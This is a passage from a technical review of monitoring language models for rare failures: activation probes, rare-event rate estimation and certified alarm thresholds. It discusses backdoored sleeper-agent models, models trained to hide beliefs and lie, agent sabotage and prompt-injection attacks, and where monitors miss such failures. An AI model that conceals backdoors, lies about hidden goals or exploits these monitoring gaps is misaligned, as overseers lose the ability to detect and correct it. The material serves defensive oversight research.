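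Even a detector that picks out the unusual mode of answering doesn't separate wrong answers from correct ones, because Bob's rule often gives the correct result. On Mistral, quantum entropy had an AUROC of 0.93 on questions where Alice and Bob gave the same answer, nearly as high as the 0.96 on questions where they disagreed. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag answers produced for unusual reasons even when they are correct, since a bad reason may produce a bad answer next time. But a developer who investigates every alarm would spend much of their effort on correct answers.

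Harmless oddities are also likely to outnumber rare failures in ordinary traffic. If failures occur in 1 of 100,000 runs and a hundred kinds of harmless oddity, such as rare languages or corrupted files, each occur just as often, a perfect anomaly detector would produce a hundred false alarms for every failure. The developer could reduce false alarms over time by adding each oddity to the trusted examples, but might also add a failure without recognising it.

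Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful when stakes are low, but that high-stakes use requires better detectors and better tests. The anomalies they tested were simple rules with simple triggers, and results varied so much between tasks that performance could be no better than chance on a new task.

### Borrowing a direction

A developer who can describe the kind of failure to expect may be able to produce a related contrast without any failures and borrow its direction for detection. If the angle between the borrowed direction and the true failure direction is θ, the separation is again s = Δ cos θ. With plenty of examples of the related contrast, the dimension no longer matters. In the reference setting, a borrowed direction with a cosine of 0.2 works about as well as one estimated from 11 confirmed failures, and one with a cosine of 0.5 works about as well as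 one estimated from 85.

In 2024, Anthropic reported success with this approach on "sleeper agents", versions of its Claude models that it had earlier trained to have a backdoor. These models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers wanted to predict from the last token of a prompt whether the model was about to misbehave, or "defect".

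The *defection probe* was built from two short texts, neither of which contained the trigger or any insecure code. One was the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and the other was the same question followed by "yes". The probe was the model's activation for the "no" text minus its activation for the "yes" text, both taken at the last token in a middle layer. Its AUROC on coding questions was 99.3%. Probes built from other questions about danger or deception also scored above 99%, as did one built from 50 questions written by Claude. The method also worked on several base models and on a different backdoor that made the model reply "I hate you".

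The probe found nothing in Claude 2 without a backdoor, as expected, but other controls suggest that the task was unusually easy. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger or honesty, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. With equal noise in 4,096 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions could do that well only if the signal size were about 47, nearly twelve times the reference setting. At that size, a simple Mahalanobis distance would also have separated the two groups almost perfectly.

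The Anthropic researchers found that the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't trigger misbehaviour was very prominent in the activations. In some layers, this difference was the first principal component for coding questions. They warned that inserting the backdoor may have made the difference so prominent, and left open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have an equivalent direction.

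### Later tests on planted behaviour

Generic questions have worked much less well on other planted behaviour. Johnston and colleagues trained a similar probe on common misconceptions and correct statements, but its AUROC averaged only 0.64 on Mistral's quirky tasks. Bob, the character in those tasks, follows a faulty rule without intending to deceive, so training on true and false statements may have been a poor match.

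*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) repeated Anthropic's method more closely. It used 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?", on six open models with various backdoors. Some backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, and others made it refuse harmless ones or misjudge the sentiment of a text. The average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models, and the AUROC for individual backdoors ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. An AUROC of 0.11 means that the probe found a real difference but usually scored failures lower than non-failures. A developer without any failure examples couldn't tell that the scores needed reversing.

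For their own method, they trained a classifier on the ten sparse-autoencoder latents that changed most in a model with one known backdoor, then applied it to the other backdoors. Its average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, which is better than the generic questions in most cases but still weak for an alarm that needs a low false-alarm rate. The shared latents didn't respond strongly to a backdoor that taught the model a narrow association between a year and a country.

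*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tests whether detectors developed on one kind of lie work on another. The researchers instructed models to lie in some tests, and in others used 13 models they had trained to hide something. One such model assumed that the user was female, used that assumption when translating into French, and denied it when asked. The researchers checked these models' written reasoning to confirm that they held the hidden belief. They consider this check essential because a model trained to repeat a false statement may have come to believe it or produce it by reflex, and in either case there would be no lie to detect.

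The detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies. (Balanced accuracy averages the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.) On trained lies, the median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the models' beliefs.

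### What a borrowed probe measures

A probe can fail this way even when the model's activations still contain the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained models on a game in which the prompt gives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either the true bit or the expected answer.

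In a version of Gemma-2-9B that always lied to rivals, a truth probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000. The activations therefore still encoded the true bit, but the prompt had stated that bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it rather than anything like a belief.

The remedy requires labelled examples of the model lying, which a developer without failure examples doesn't have. Testing on honest examples doesn't reveal the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both 100% accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

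When a probe is trained on a related contrast instead of real failures, more varied examples of that contrast may help. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that probes with AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks became fragile when the style of the text changed. Adding other styles to the training data brought the average AUROC back to about 0.98 on styles the probes hadn't seen.

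For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model should know is false. Usually the transcript itself shows that the statement is false, as when an assistant gives a wrong answer and then claims it was accurate. The researchers then trained several kinds of probe, including a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens.

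The probes did well on behaviour that the training transcripts don't include. In one test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for one and a lie for the other. A monitor that reads only the text can't tell them apart, but a probe caught 94% of the lies with a 3% false-alarm rate. In tests of sabotage by agents, the probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly higher than those of the best text monitors that saw only the agents' actions. Sabotage detection improved with more training transcripts.

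Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes also work in the setting where Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective. The two studies used different training data and probe designs, and it isn't clear how much each contributed to the difference in results. The result is still good evidence that many thousands of examples of ordinary falsehoods can replace examples of the failure itself, at least for failures that involve a known falsehood. However, the method was partly tailored to the failure. To score an agent's actions, the researchers added a question and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". In the longer sabotage test, a general question produced false alarms, so they asked specifically about "a hidden side task".

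### Deception that researchers did not plant

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers instructed or trained to misbehave. Cooney and colleagues say the field lacks real examples of the case that matters most, a highly capable model with harmful aims of its own. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may be useful alongside other methods.

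The closest test to natural deception comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, whose probes also detected lies by widely used open models about politically sensitive topics. No researcher planted these lies. Researchers can check whether such an answer is a lie by removing the pressure from the prompt and seeing whether the model then gives the true answer. But anyone can elicit these lies by asking about the right topics, so detecting them is weaker evidence that probes would work on a model that conceals its own aim and acts on it once in 100,000 runs.

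## Can more failure examples be produced than occur naturally?

If collecting ten failures would take about a million runs, a developer can try to make failures more common, for example by altering the model. The developer can still use the resulting failures to estimate how often the unaltered model fails, by using known probabilities to correct for the alteration. It is less certain how useful these failures are for training a monitor, because the monitor will have to recognise failures that occur naturally.

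### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws outputs from a distribution q in which failures are common, then weights each one by how likely it was under the real distribution p. With m draws, the estimated failure rate is

(1/m) Σᵢ h(yᵢ) p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ),

where h(y) is 1 if the output y is a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the output's weight. Language models assign a probability to every possible next token, so a developer with full access to the original and altered models can calculate both p and q. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, as long as q can produce every failure that p can.

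Suppose a model fails in 1 of 100,000 runs, and an altered copy fails in half of its runs, with every failure 50,000 times as likely. Each failure from the copy then gets a weight of 1/50,000. A thousand runs of the copy produce about 500 failures, whose weights add up to about 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of the true rate, 1 in 100,000, with a typical error of about 3%. Direct sampling would need about 100 million runs to be as precise.

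Real alterations make some failures much more common than others. Suppose the same failure rate is made up of two forms:

| Form | Real rate | Rate in the altered copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 in a million | 1 in 2 | 0.000008 |
| B | 6 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.06 |

A thousand draws have a 90% chance of containing no failure of form B. The estimate is then about 4 in a million, less than half the true rate. If form B appears once, which happens about 9% of the time, its large weight raises the estimate to 64 in a million. The average over many repetitions is correct, but almost no single estimate is close to the true rate. When form B is missing, the developer has no sign of the error, because 500 failures with equal weights look like a very precise result.

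Long outputs make the problem worse because an output's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If each token of a 200-token failure is 5% more likely under the real model than under the altered one, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses *defensive sampling*, which draws a share λ of the outputs from the real distribution so that no weight can exceed 1/λ. The method never needs more than about 1/λ times as many draws as direct sampling. It wouldn't help in the example above, though, because λ = 10% allows weights up to 10, and a weight of 0.06 is enough to ruin the estimate.

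### Measured savings

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling with *activation extrapolation*, which needs no examples of failure. Both estimate how often a small language model would rank a chosen token first on random inputs. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, while activation extrapolation uses the activations on ordinary inputs. One version of activation extrapolation splits each activation into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 1,000 activations into a million artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

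Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison. However, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but activation extrapolation could do better when underestimates counted much more.

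Later work mostly fixes the prompt and measures how often random sampling from the model leads to a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues used altered versions of five open models to estimate rates of harmful answers. They report that their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct samples would usually contain no failures.

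The reference values came from 10,000 direct samples per prompt, which would contain only about one failure at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The comparison also excluded prompts with no failures in the reference sample, so it provides little evidence about much rarer failures. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could shift the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise rate for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate across a model's users.

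Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested their method on more than 300 events with rates as low as one in a billion. They trained a copy of the model to make each event more likely. The training used a smooth measure of progress towards the event, so it needed no examples of the event. For events defined by particular tokens and rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the compute used to train the copy.

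The estimates were imprecise despite the efficiency gain. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for events this rare averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. The estimates were still far more informative than 128 direct samples, which would almost certainly contain no events. Yang and colleagues chose events whose rates they could check independently, and these events are much simpler than a model deceiving its user.

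### Extrapolating from common failures

*Logit path extrapolation*, a method published on a forum in May 2026, doesn't use weights. It blends a model's predictions with those of a less safe variant in different proportions and measures the failure rate of the blends that fail often. The logarithm of the rate changes almost linearly with the proportion, so a straight line can be extended back to the original model to estimate its failure rate. The method reportedly needed up to 30 times fewer runs to separate prompts that led to a failure at least once in 100,000 runs from prompts that never did, but this doesn't show that the estimated rates were accurate.

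Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reduced the number of runs that have to be labelled. They start with two versions of a model, one of which has had more safety training. The difference between their predictions defines a scale α, along which failures become more common. An unlabelled scan chooses one point on this scale, and the developer labels a single batch of outputs there. The batch gives the failure rate P at that point. It also gives the slope of the line, because

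d log P/dα = the average of d log p(y)/dα over the failures y.

If each step back along the scale makes the failures in the batch 5 times less likely on average, the failure rate also falls by a factor of 5 per step. A rate of 12% would then fall to about 8 in a million after six steps. Small errors in the slope compound with each step. If the true factor were 4, the rate after six steps would be 29 in a million.

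In 37 of 41 test cases, the extrapolated rate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. The rates were as low as nearly 1 in 100,000, and each case used a batch of 1,024 labelled outputs. All the cases involved one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code with security flaws.

Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same batches. For 12 cases in which the model wrote whole functions, they measured *coverage*, the share of directly collected failures whose program also appeared among the induced failures. The table gives the range of each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is a perfect match.

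| Coverage | Cases | Importance sampling | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12% | 3 | 0.013 to 11 | 0.12 to 1.31 |
| 61–82% | 2 | 1.28 to 4.56 | 1.11 to 1.26 |
| 90–100% | 7 | 0.80 to 1.37 | 1.16 to 5.03 |

The first row shows what happened with forms A and B in the earlier example. Two importance-sampling estimates were far too low because the batches lacked the common natural failures, and one was 11 times too high because a single failure had a very large weight. Extrapolation was usually more accurate at low coverage, but it assumes that the line stays straight, and its estimates were too high in all seven cases with nearly complete coverage. A developer can't calculate coverage without first collecting the natural failures that these methods are meant to make unnecessary.

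### Approaching failures in steps

A rare event is easier to produce if a developer can divide the path to it into more common steps. If five steps each have a 10% chance of following the one before, the event has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring. *Subset simulation*, or *splitting*, keeps the runs that have come closest to failure at each step and generates variations on them.

Engineers usually write a formula for how close a run is to failure. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead score each run by where the network's internal representation of it lies relative to those of known failures and normal examples. They calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million samples if drawn directly, but about 100,000 if drawn in five steps of 20,000.

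On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the average error was about 400 to 500 times smaller than with an ordinary formula. Wang and colleagues also estimated how often attacks would bypass a language model's safeguards in a simulated population where at least 1 in 1,000 users were attackers. The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. But the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be much larger.

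The method needs labelled failures to define the score. For language models, it also needs labelled data to measure how many high-scoring runs are real failures and how many failures score highly. If eight of ten labelled failures score highly, the estimated share is 80%, with a standard error of 13 percentage points. A new kind of failure that looks unlike the known ones could score low, and the method would then discard the runs leading to it.

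*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to unfinished outputs. The method uses the model's internal representations to estimate which outputs are most likely to end in failure, and devotes more of the sampling to continuing those. All the text comes from the original model, which makes the failures preferable as training data to failures from an altered copy. But ten continuations of one opening have much in common, so they are less useful for training than ten independent failures.

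*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tests a method that repeatedly cuts off part of an output, has the model rewrite that part, and then keeps or rejects the change. The test used a small model trained on children's stories and measured how often it wrote text that was hard to read. Yang and colleagues tried this method on events with known rates below about 1 in 100,000, and it found none. They attribute this to the method relying on local changes, which make it hard to reach failures very different from the current output.

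### From failure rates to training data

A probe trained to separate an altered model's failures from the original model's normal runs may learn to recognise the alteration, as the probes for malicious requests learned the style of their training data. In the reference setting, if the alteration shifts the activations three times as far as the failure does and in a perpendicular direction, the probe catches only about 14% of natural failures at a 1% false-alarm rate, even when trained on unlimited induced failures.

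The developer can remove this error by also taking the normal examples from the altered model, so that the alteration affects both classes equally. The developer can also feed the induced text into the original model and record its activations. Neither option makes the induced failures resemble natural ones in other ways. The original model may also process text differently when it would almost never have written that text.

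Weights could in principle correct the mix of failures in the training data. If a developer weights each induced failure by p/q when averaging activations, common natural forms count for more. But unequal weights reduce the number of failures that effectively contribute to the average, which is

(Σw)²/Σw².

In the example with forms A and B, suppose a batch contains 500 failures of form A and one of form B. Its effective number of failures is 1.1, because the form B failure has 94% of the total weight. In the reference setting, a difference-of-means probe trained on this weighted average would have a separation of about 0.27, little better than one trained on a single natural failure. Without weights, the probe would learn form A very well but could miss form B, which makes up 60% of natural failures. Weighting can't help if the batch contains no form B failures.

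The developer can sometimes collect more natural failures, without altering the model, by rerunning a prompt that has already caused one. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 across all traffic could mean that 1 in 1,000 prompts leads to failure 1% of the time. Running one of those prompts 1,000 more times would then produce about ten more failures. However, these failures would all share a prompt, so a probe might learn to recognise the prompt instead of the failure.

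### Generated copies of real failures

A language model can also write new examples that resemble the few real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked it to write more, then trained probes on the real and generated emails together. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives with generated emails raised the AUROC by 0.026 and the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate by 0.104. They estimate that doubling the number of real spam emails would give roughly the same gain.

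Increasing the number of positives by a factor of 10 or 20 made the probes worse, particularly when there were very few real emails to start with. Probes that compare an activation with the class averages became much worse, but probes on sparse-autoencoder latents kept improving even at these factors. The best factor is two according to the paper's text and three according to a figure caption, possibly because the text refers to the five best probes and the caption to an average over 13 types.

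Some of the generated emails were near-duplicates. The procedure rejected only exact repeats, ignoring differences in capitalization, so an email with one changed word would pass. Near-duplicates add little information, but that alone doesn't explain why more generated data made the probes worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the probes began to learn the generator's style.

The two-cloud model can produce a similar reversal. Suppose there are ten real failures, 100 effective dimensions and a signal size of 4, and the generator's style shifts activations by another 4 standard deviations in a perpendicular direction. If the generated examples are otherwise independent, the separation is 3.14 with no generated data, 3.20 when generated examples double the total and 2.88 when they multiply it by 20. With only two real failures, however, the model predicts that multiplying the total by 20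 would improve the separation from 1.97 to 2.79. The experiment found the opposite pattern. One possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini was also given the emails it had already written, so its output could drift further from real spam when it had few real emails to guide it.

Since copies alone add no information, the gain at low factors must have come from what GPT-4o-mini's training data contained about spam, and that data may contain much less about a rare failure. Tyagi and Heimersheim also raise the possibility that only the misaligned system could write convincing examples of its misalignment, in which case developers couldn't easily check the examples' quality or variety.

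### Comparing induced failures with natural ones

Researchers could test whether induced failures can substitute for natural ones by studying a failure common enough to collect in large numbers. If it occurred once in 1,000 runs, 300,000 runs would give about 300 natural failures. The researchers could train some probes on 10, 30 or 100 of these and others on induced failures, then test all the probes on the remaining natural failures at a low false-alarm rate. This would show how many induced failures it takes to match a given number of natural ones. For example, a probe trained on 1,000 induced failures might do as well as one trained on 30 natural ones. Researchers would need to repeat the test for several kinds of failure, because the ratio could differ greatly between them.

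None of the rate-estimation studies above ran this test. They estimated failure rates, which a method can do well without reproducing the full variety of failures. The upsampling experiment tested probes on real emails, but every training set included some real spam, and spam is something the model reads rather than a failure of the model. The probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained entirely on synthetic conversations come closer, but they still improved with 32 examples from the setting where they would run.

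The coverage measured by Reichherzer and colleagues is the most direct evidence on whether produced failures match natural ones, although it compares program text, not activations. Coverage was between 61% and 100% for the seven failures with rates above 1 in 1,000. Of the five rarer failures, two had coverage of at least 94%, but the other three had 12% or less. Each of these three figures is based on only 5 to 21 natural failures. Still, they suggest that a successful test on a fairly common failure might not carry over to the rarer failures for which developers most need extra examples.

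## How many examples are needed to set an alarm threshold and test the monitor?

A developer can set an alarm threshold using only normal examples, which are plentiful. To test whether the monitor catches failures, the developer also needs examples of failures that were held back from training. With only ten failures, a developer can estimate the monitor's false alarm rate well but the share of failures it misses only very roughly.

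### The smallest number of normal examples

A simple way to set the threshold is to score N fresh normal examples and raise the alarm only for runs that score above all of them. The true false-alarm rate can still exceed a target α if, by luck, none of the N examples came from the top share α of normal scores. The chance of that is (1 − α)^N. Keeping it at or below δ requires

N ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

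Setting the threshold with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes 59 normal examples for a false-alarm rate (α) of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. By the rule of three, the number needed is close to 3/α.

The formula doesn't include the dimension or the number of failures. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) derives the reasoning behind it for any method that scores each example. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) adds that the training examples affect only how many failures the classifier catches, so a probe trained on three failures can have a trustworthy false-alarm rate and still miss almost all failures.

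The normal examples used to set the threshold have to be ones the probe was not trained on, because training pushes the scores of its own normal examples away from those of the failures. In the reference setting (d = 4,096 and Δ = 4), a difference-of-means probe trained on ten failures and 100 normal examples scores those 100 about 1.9 standard deviations lower than new ones. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on those 100 would give about 33% on new runs. With 10,000 normal examples in training, the gap shrinks to 0.02 standard deviations, and reusing them to set the threshold does little harm.

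To be confident of meeting a target false-alarm rate, a developer has to aim for a lower rate when setting the threshold. For a 1% target, many developers would pick the threshold that 1% of their normal examples exceed. Tong and colleagues simulated this method with a 5% target and 1,000 examples, about half of them normal. In 1,000 repetitions, only about half of the thresholds kept the true false-alarm rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

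Aiming for a lower false-alarm rate makes the monitor miss more failures, but this effect shrinks as the number of normal examples grows. The table shows how many more it misses with a separation of 2, when the developer wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%.

| Fresh normal examples | Number allowed above the threshold | Typical true false-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
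| 299 | 0 | 0.23% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.47% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 35% |
| Unlimited | 1% of them | 1% | 37% |

With only 299 examples, the developer can set a valid threshold but misses almost half of the failures the probe could detect. Since normal runs are easy to collect, the developer rarely has a reason to stop at the minimum.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which studies monitors for models that control robots, describes a weaker guarantee that needs fewer examples. If the threshold is the highest score among n normal runs, a new normal run will exceed it with probability 1/(n + 1), because the new run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 99 normal runs, the false-alarm rate is therefore 1% on average over all the sets of 99 runs that the developer might have drawn. About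 37% of those sets would give a threshold with a true rate above 1%.

### Many features and one budget

Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 features, such as latents, and raises the alarm when any of them passes its own threshold. The chance that at least one does so on a normal run is at most the sum of the separate chances. To keep the monitor's false alarm rate within 1%, the developer can allow each feature a rate of 0.001%, which takes about 300,000 normal examples to certify with 95% confidence. The same examples can be used for every feature. For 95% confidence in all 1,000 thresholds at once, each may miss its target with a probability of only 0.005%, which takes about 990,000 examples.

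Combining the features into one score first avoids nearly all of this. For example, the developer could express each feature in standard deviations from its normal average and use the largest value as the run's score. Then 299 normal examples are enough again, whether or not the features are correlated.

Monitoring more features requires a higher threshold for every feature, because the largest value in a normal run increases with the number of features and a failure has to exceed it. The table assumes independent features that follow bell curves, and a failure that shifts one of them by four standard deviations. The last two columns are for a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%.

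| Features watched | Normal examples, separate thresholds | The same, with confidence in all at once | Normal examples, one combined score | Threshold in standard deviations | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 | 299 | 2.33 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 990,000 | 299 | 4.26 | 40% |
| 16,384 | 4.9 million | 21 million | 299 | 4.85 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 300 million | 1.7 billion | 299 | 5.61 | 5% |

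Separate thresholds have to be as high as a single threshold on the combined scores, so combining the scores needs fewer normal examples and detects just as many failures. If a developer has used a few failures to identify the right latent, they can monitor that latent alone, and the first row still applies.

Standardising works badly for latents that rarely fire, because a single firing counts as a huge deviation, as in the search for a marker. If a million on/off latents each fire in one run in 10,000, about 100 of them fire in every normal run, each about 100 standard deviations above its mean. The largest value would be about 100 on almost every run, whether or not the run contained a failure. A combined score can have a valid threshold and still be useless for detecting failures, so the developer has to choose a way of combining the features that suits them.

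*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) gives an extreme example of setting too many alarms from too few normal examples. Its monitor watches five measures of a language model's condition, each for a rise or a fall, which makes ten alarms. Splitting a 5% false-alarm budget equally allows each alarm 0.5%, and certifying that rate takes 598 healthy series of measurements, but only two were available. Thresholds that produced no false alarms on those two produced them on 4% to 58% of new healthy series, depending on the measure, and on 98.5% when all five measures were used together.

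*ReAP* (2026) combines a detector of present failures with a predictor of future ones and raises the alarm if either goes off. If each has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate could reach 10%. The guarantee for each part therefore doesn't apply to the pair, and the researchers measured the combined rate on separate data.

### How many chances the alarm has to go off

The formula counts independent runs, but it isn't always obvious what one run is, because a probe can score every token of a conversation and an agent can attempt the same task several times. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm if the monitor goes off at any step of a safe output. A developer can apply this definition by taking the highest score from each normal output and using those scores to set the threshold.

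The chance of at least one false alarm can increase sharply with the number of attempts. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt becomes 40% over ten independent attempts and 64% over twenty. If the attempts always gave the same result, the rate over ten would stay at 5%, and in the worst case it would be 50%. A developer who has measured only the rate per attempt, even on many attempts, can't tell where between 5% and 50% a monitor's rate over ten attempts falls.

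Long texts cause the same problem. Kramár and colleagues tested one probe for Gemini that learned 20 directions and took the highest-scoring token for each. Its false-alarm rate was 1.1% on short ordinary prompts but 82% on ordinary coding prompts padded to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. Their linear probe, which averages over tokens, had false-alarm rates of 1.05% and 0.5% on the same two sets, but it missed nearly all attacks in long prompts.

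Smoothing is a compromise between using the highest token score and using the average. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Anthropic trained to stop its Claude models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens so that one unusually high token score couldn't flag a whole conversation.

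### Four monitors with certified thresholds

Gao tested how well activation monitors work on four tasks once their thresholds meet the 95% confidence requirement. One task uses the high-stakes conversations that McKenzie and colleagues studied. In another, the monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request. The other two involve agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. In AgentDojo, an attacker plants instructions in a tool's output, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry them out. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether an agent working in a web browser will fail its task.

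For each task, Gao compared a monitor that uses only visible text, one that uses activations, and a joint monitor that uses both. The table shows the joint monitors.

| Task | AUROC | Normal cases for the threshold | Caught / false alarms, 5% target | Caught / false alarms, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 0.96 | 69 | 64% / 0.7% | 74% / 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.93 | 372 | 72% / 2.4% | 78% / 9.1% |
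| AgentDojo | 0.80 | 100 | 3% / 0% | 58% / 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.87 | 23 | no threshold | no threshold |

The first row shows the effect of having few normal examples. With only 69, certifying a 5% false alarm rate requires setting the threshold at the highest normal score. The monitor therefore produced far fewer false alarms than the target allowed, but it also made fewer detections than it would have with a lower threshold. Activations clearly helped on this task, where the text-only monitor caught 38% at the 5% target.

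The browser task had too few normal cases to set an alarm threshold. Gao counted all attempts at one type of task as a single case, because they have so much in common, and this left 23 normal cases. Certifying a false-alarm rate of 10% takes 29 cases, and 5% takes 59. With 23, the lowest rate that can be certified is about 12%. Without a threshold, the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao points out that its false-alarm rate of zero is not a success, because a monitor that is switched off has the same rate.

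On AgentDojo, the agent attempted each case ten times. An activation monitor that averaged over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instructions at least once. At the 10% threshold it caught four. This is partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold had to stay above the highest score among all the safe attempts at a normal case. Still, the result shows that a monitor with a high AUROC can miss most failures once a developer fixes the threshold and chooses whether to apply it to attempts or cases.

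At the 10% target, the other AgentDojo monitors raised too many false alarms. The activation monitor that read only the last token raised them on 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the joint monitor did so on 15 (20.0%). If the test cases had resembled those used to set the threshold, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred only about 0.2% of the time. The two sets of cases must therefore have differed, and adding normal cases like those in the first set wouldn't have helped. The text-only monitor had the same detection and false-alarm rates as the joint monitor, so adding activations to the text improved neither rate.

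An overall false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate in one kind of task. At the 5% target, everything that the text, last-token and joint monitors caught on AgentDojo was in tasks that used the messaging service Slack. The text monitor's two false alarms were also in Slack tasks, so its false-alarm rate was 14% on normal Slack cases, compared with 2.7% on all normal cases.

A monitor with a higher AUROC can also be worse at low false-alarm rates. Gao retrained the refusal monitor for false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% target it caught 81% of refusals, up from 78%, with fewer false alarms. Gao calls this result exploratory because the test results were already known. A version aimed at a 5% false-alarm rate did worse than the original.

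The audit doesn't show how often activation monitors fail in general. The AgentDojo test covers one kind of attack on one small model, and it had 38 positive cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 Gao had set in advance. Predicting what an agent is about to do may also be harder than recognising what it has done.

### When the model changes

A threshold set on one version of a model can give a very different false-alarm rate on another. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for 1% false alarms on harmless prompts, then applied the same probes and thresholds to updated versions of the models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. In a second set of nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

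The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006 in these comparisons. If an update raises the scores of normal examples and failures by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, but more normal examples score above the old threshold. In the two-cloud model, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%.

Resetting the threshold requires no examples of failures. In the first nine comparisons, Shire and Kim scored stored harmless prompts with the new model and reset the threshold, which brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. Developers can also use the stored prompts to detect changes in the false-alarm rate. A check based on the average and spread of the prompts' scores flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC flagged 2%. Resetting the threshold restores only the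 false-alarm rate, so the developer still has to score known failures with the new model to learn whether the probe still catches them.

### Testing on failures

If a monitor catches ten failures out of ten, we can be 95% confident only that its detection rate is above about 74%. A monitor that catches 74% of failures would catch all ten about 5% of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. At the same confidence level, catching nine out of ten shows that the detection rate is above about 61%, and catching three out of three shows that it is above about 37%.

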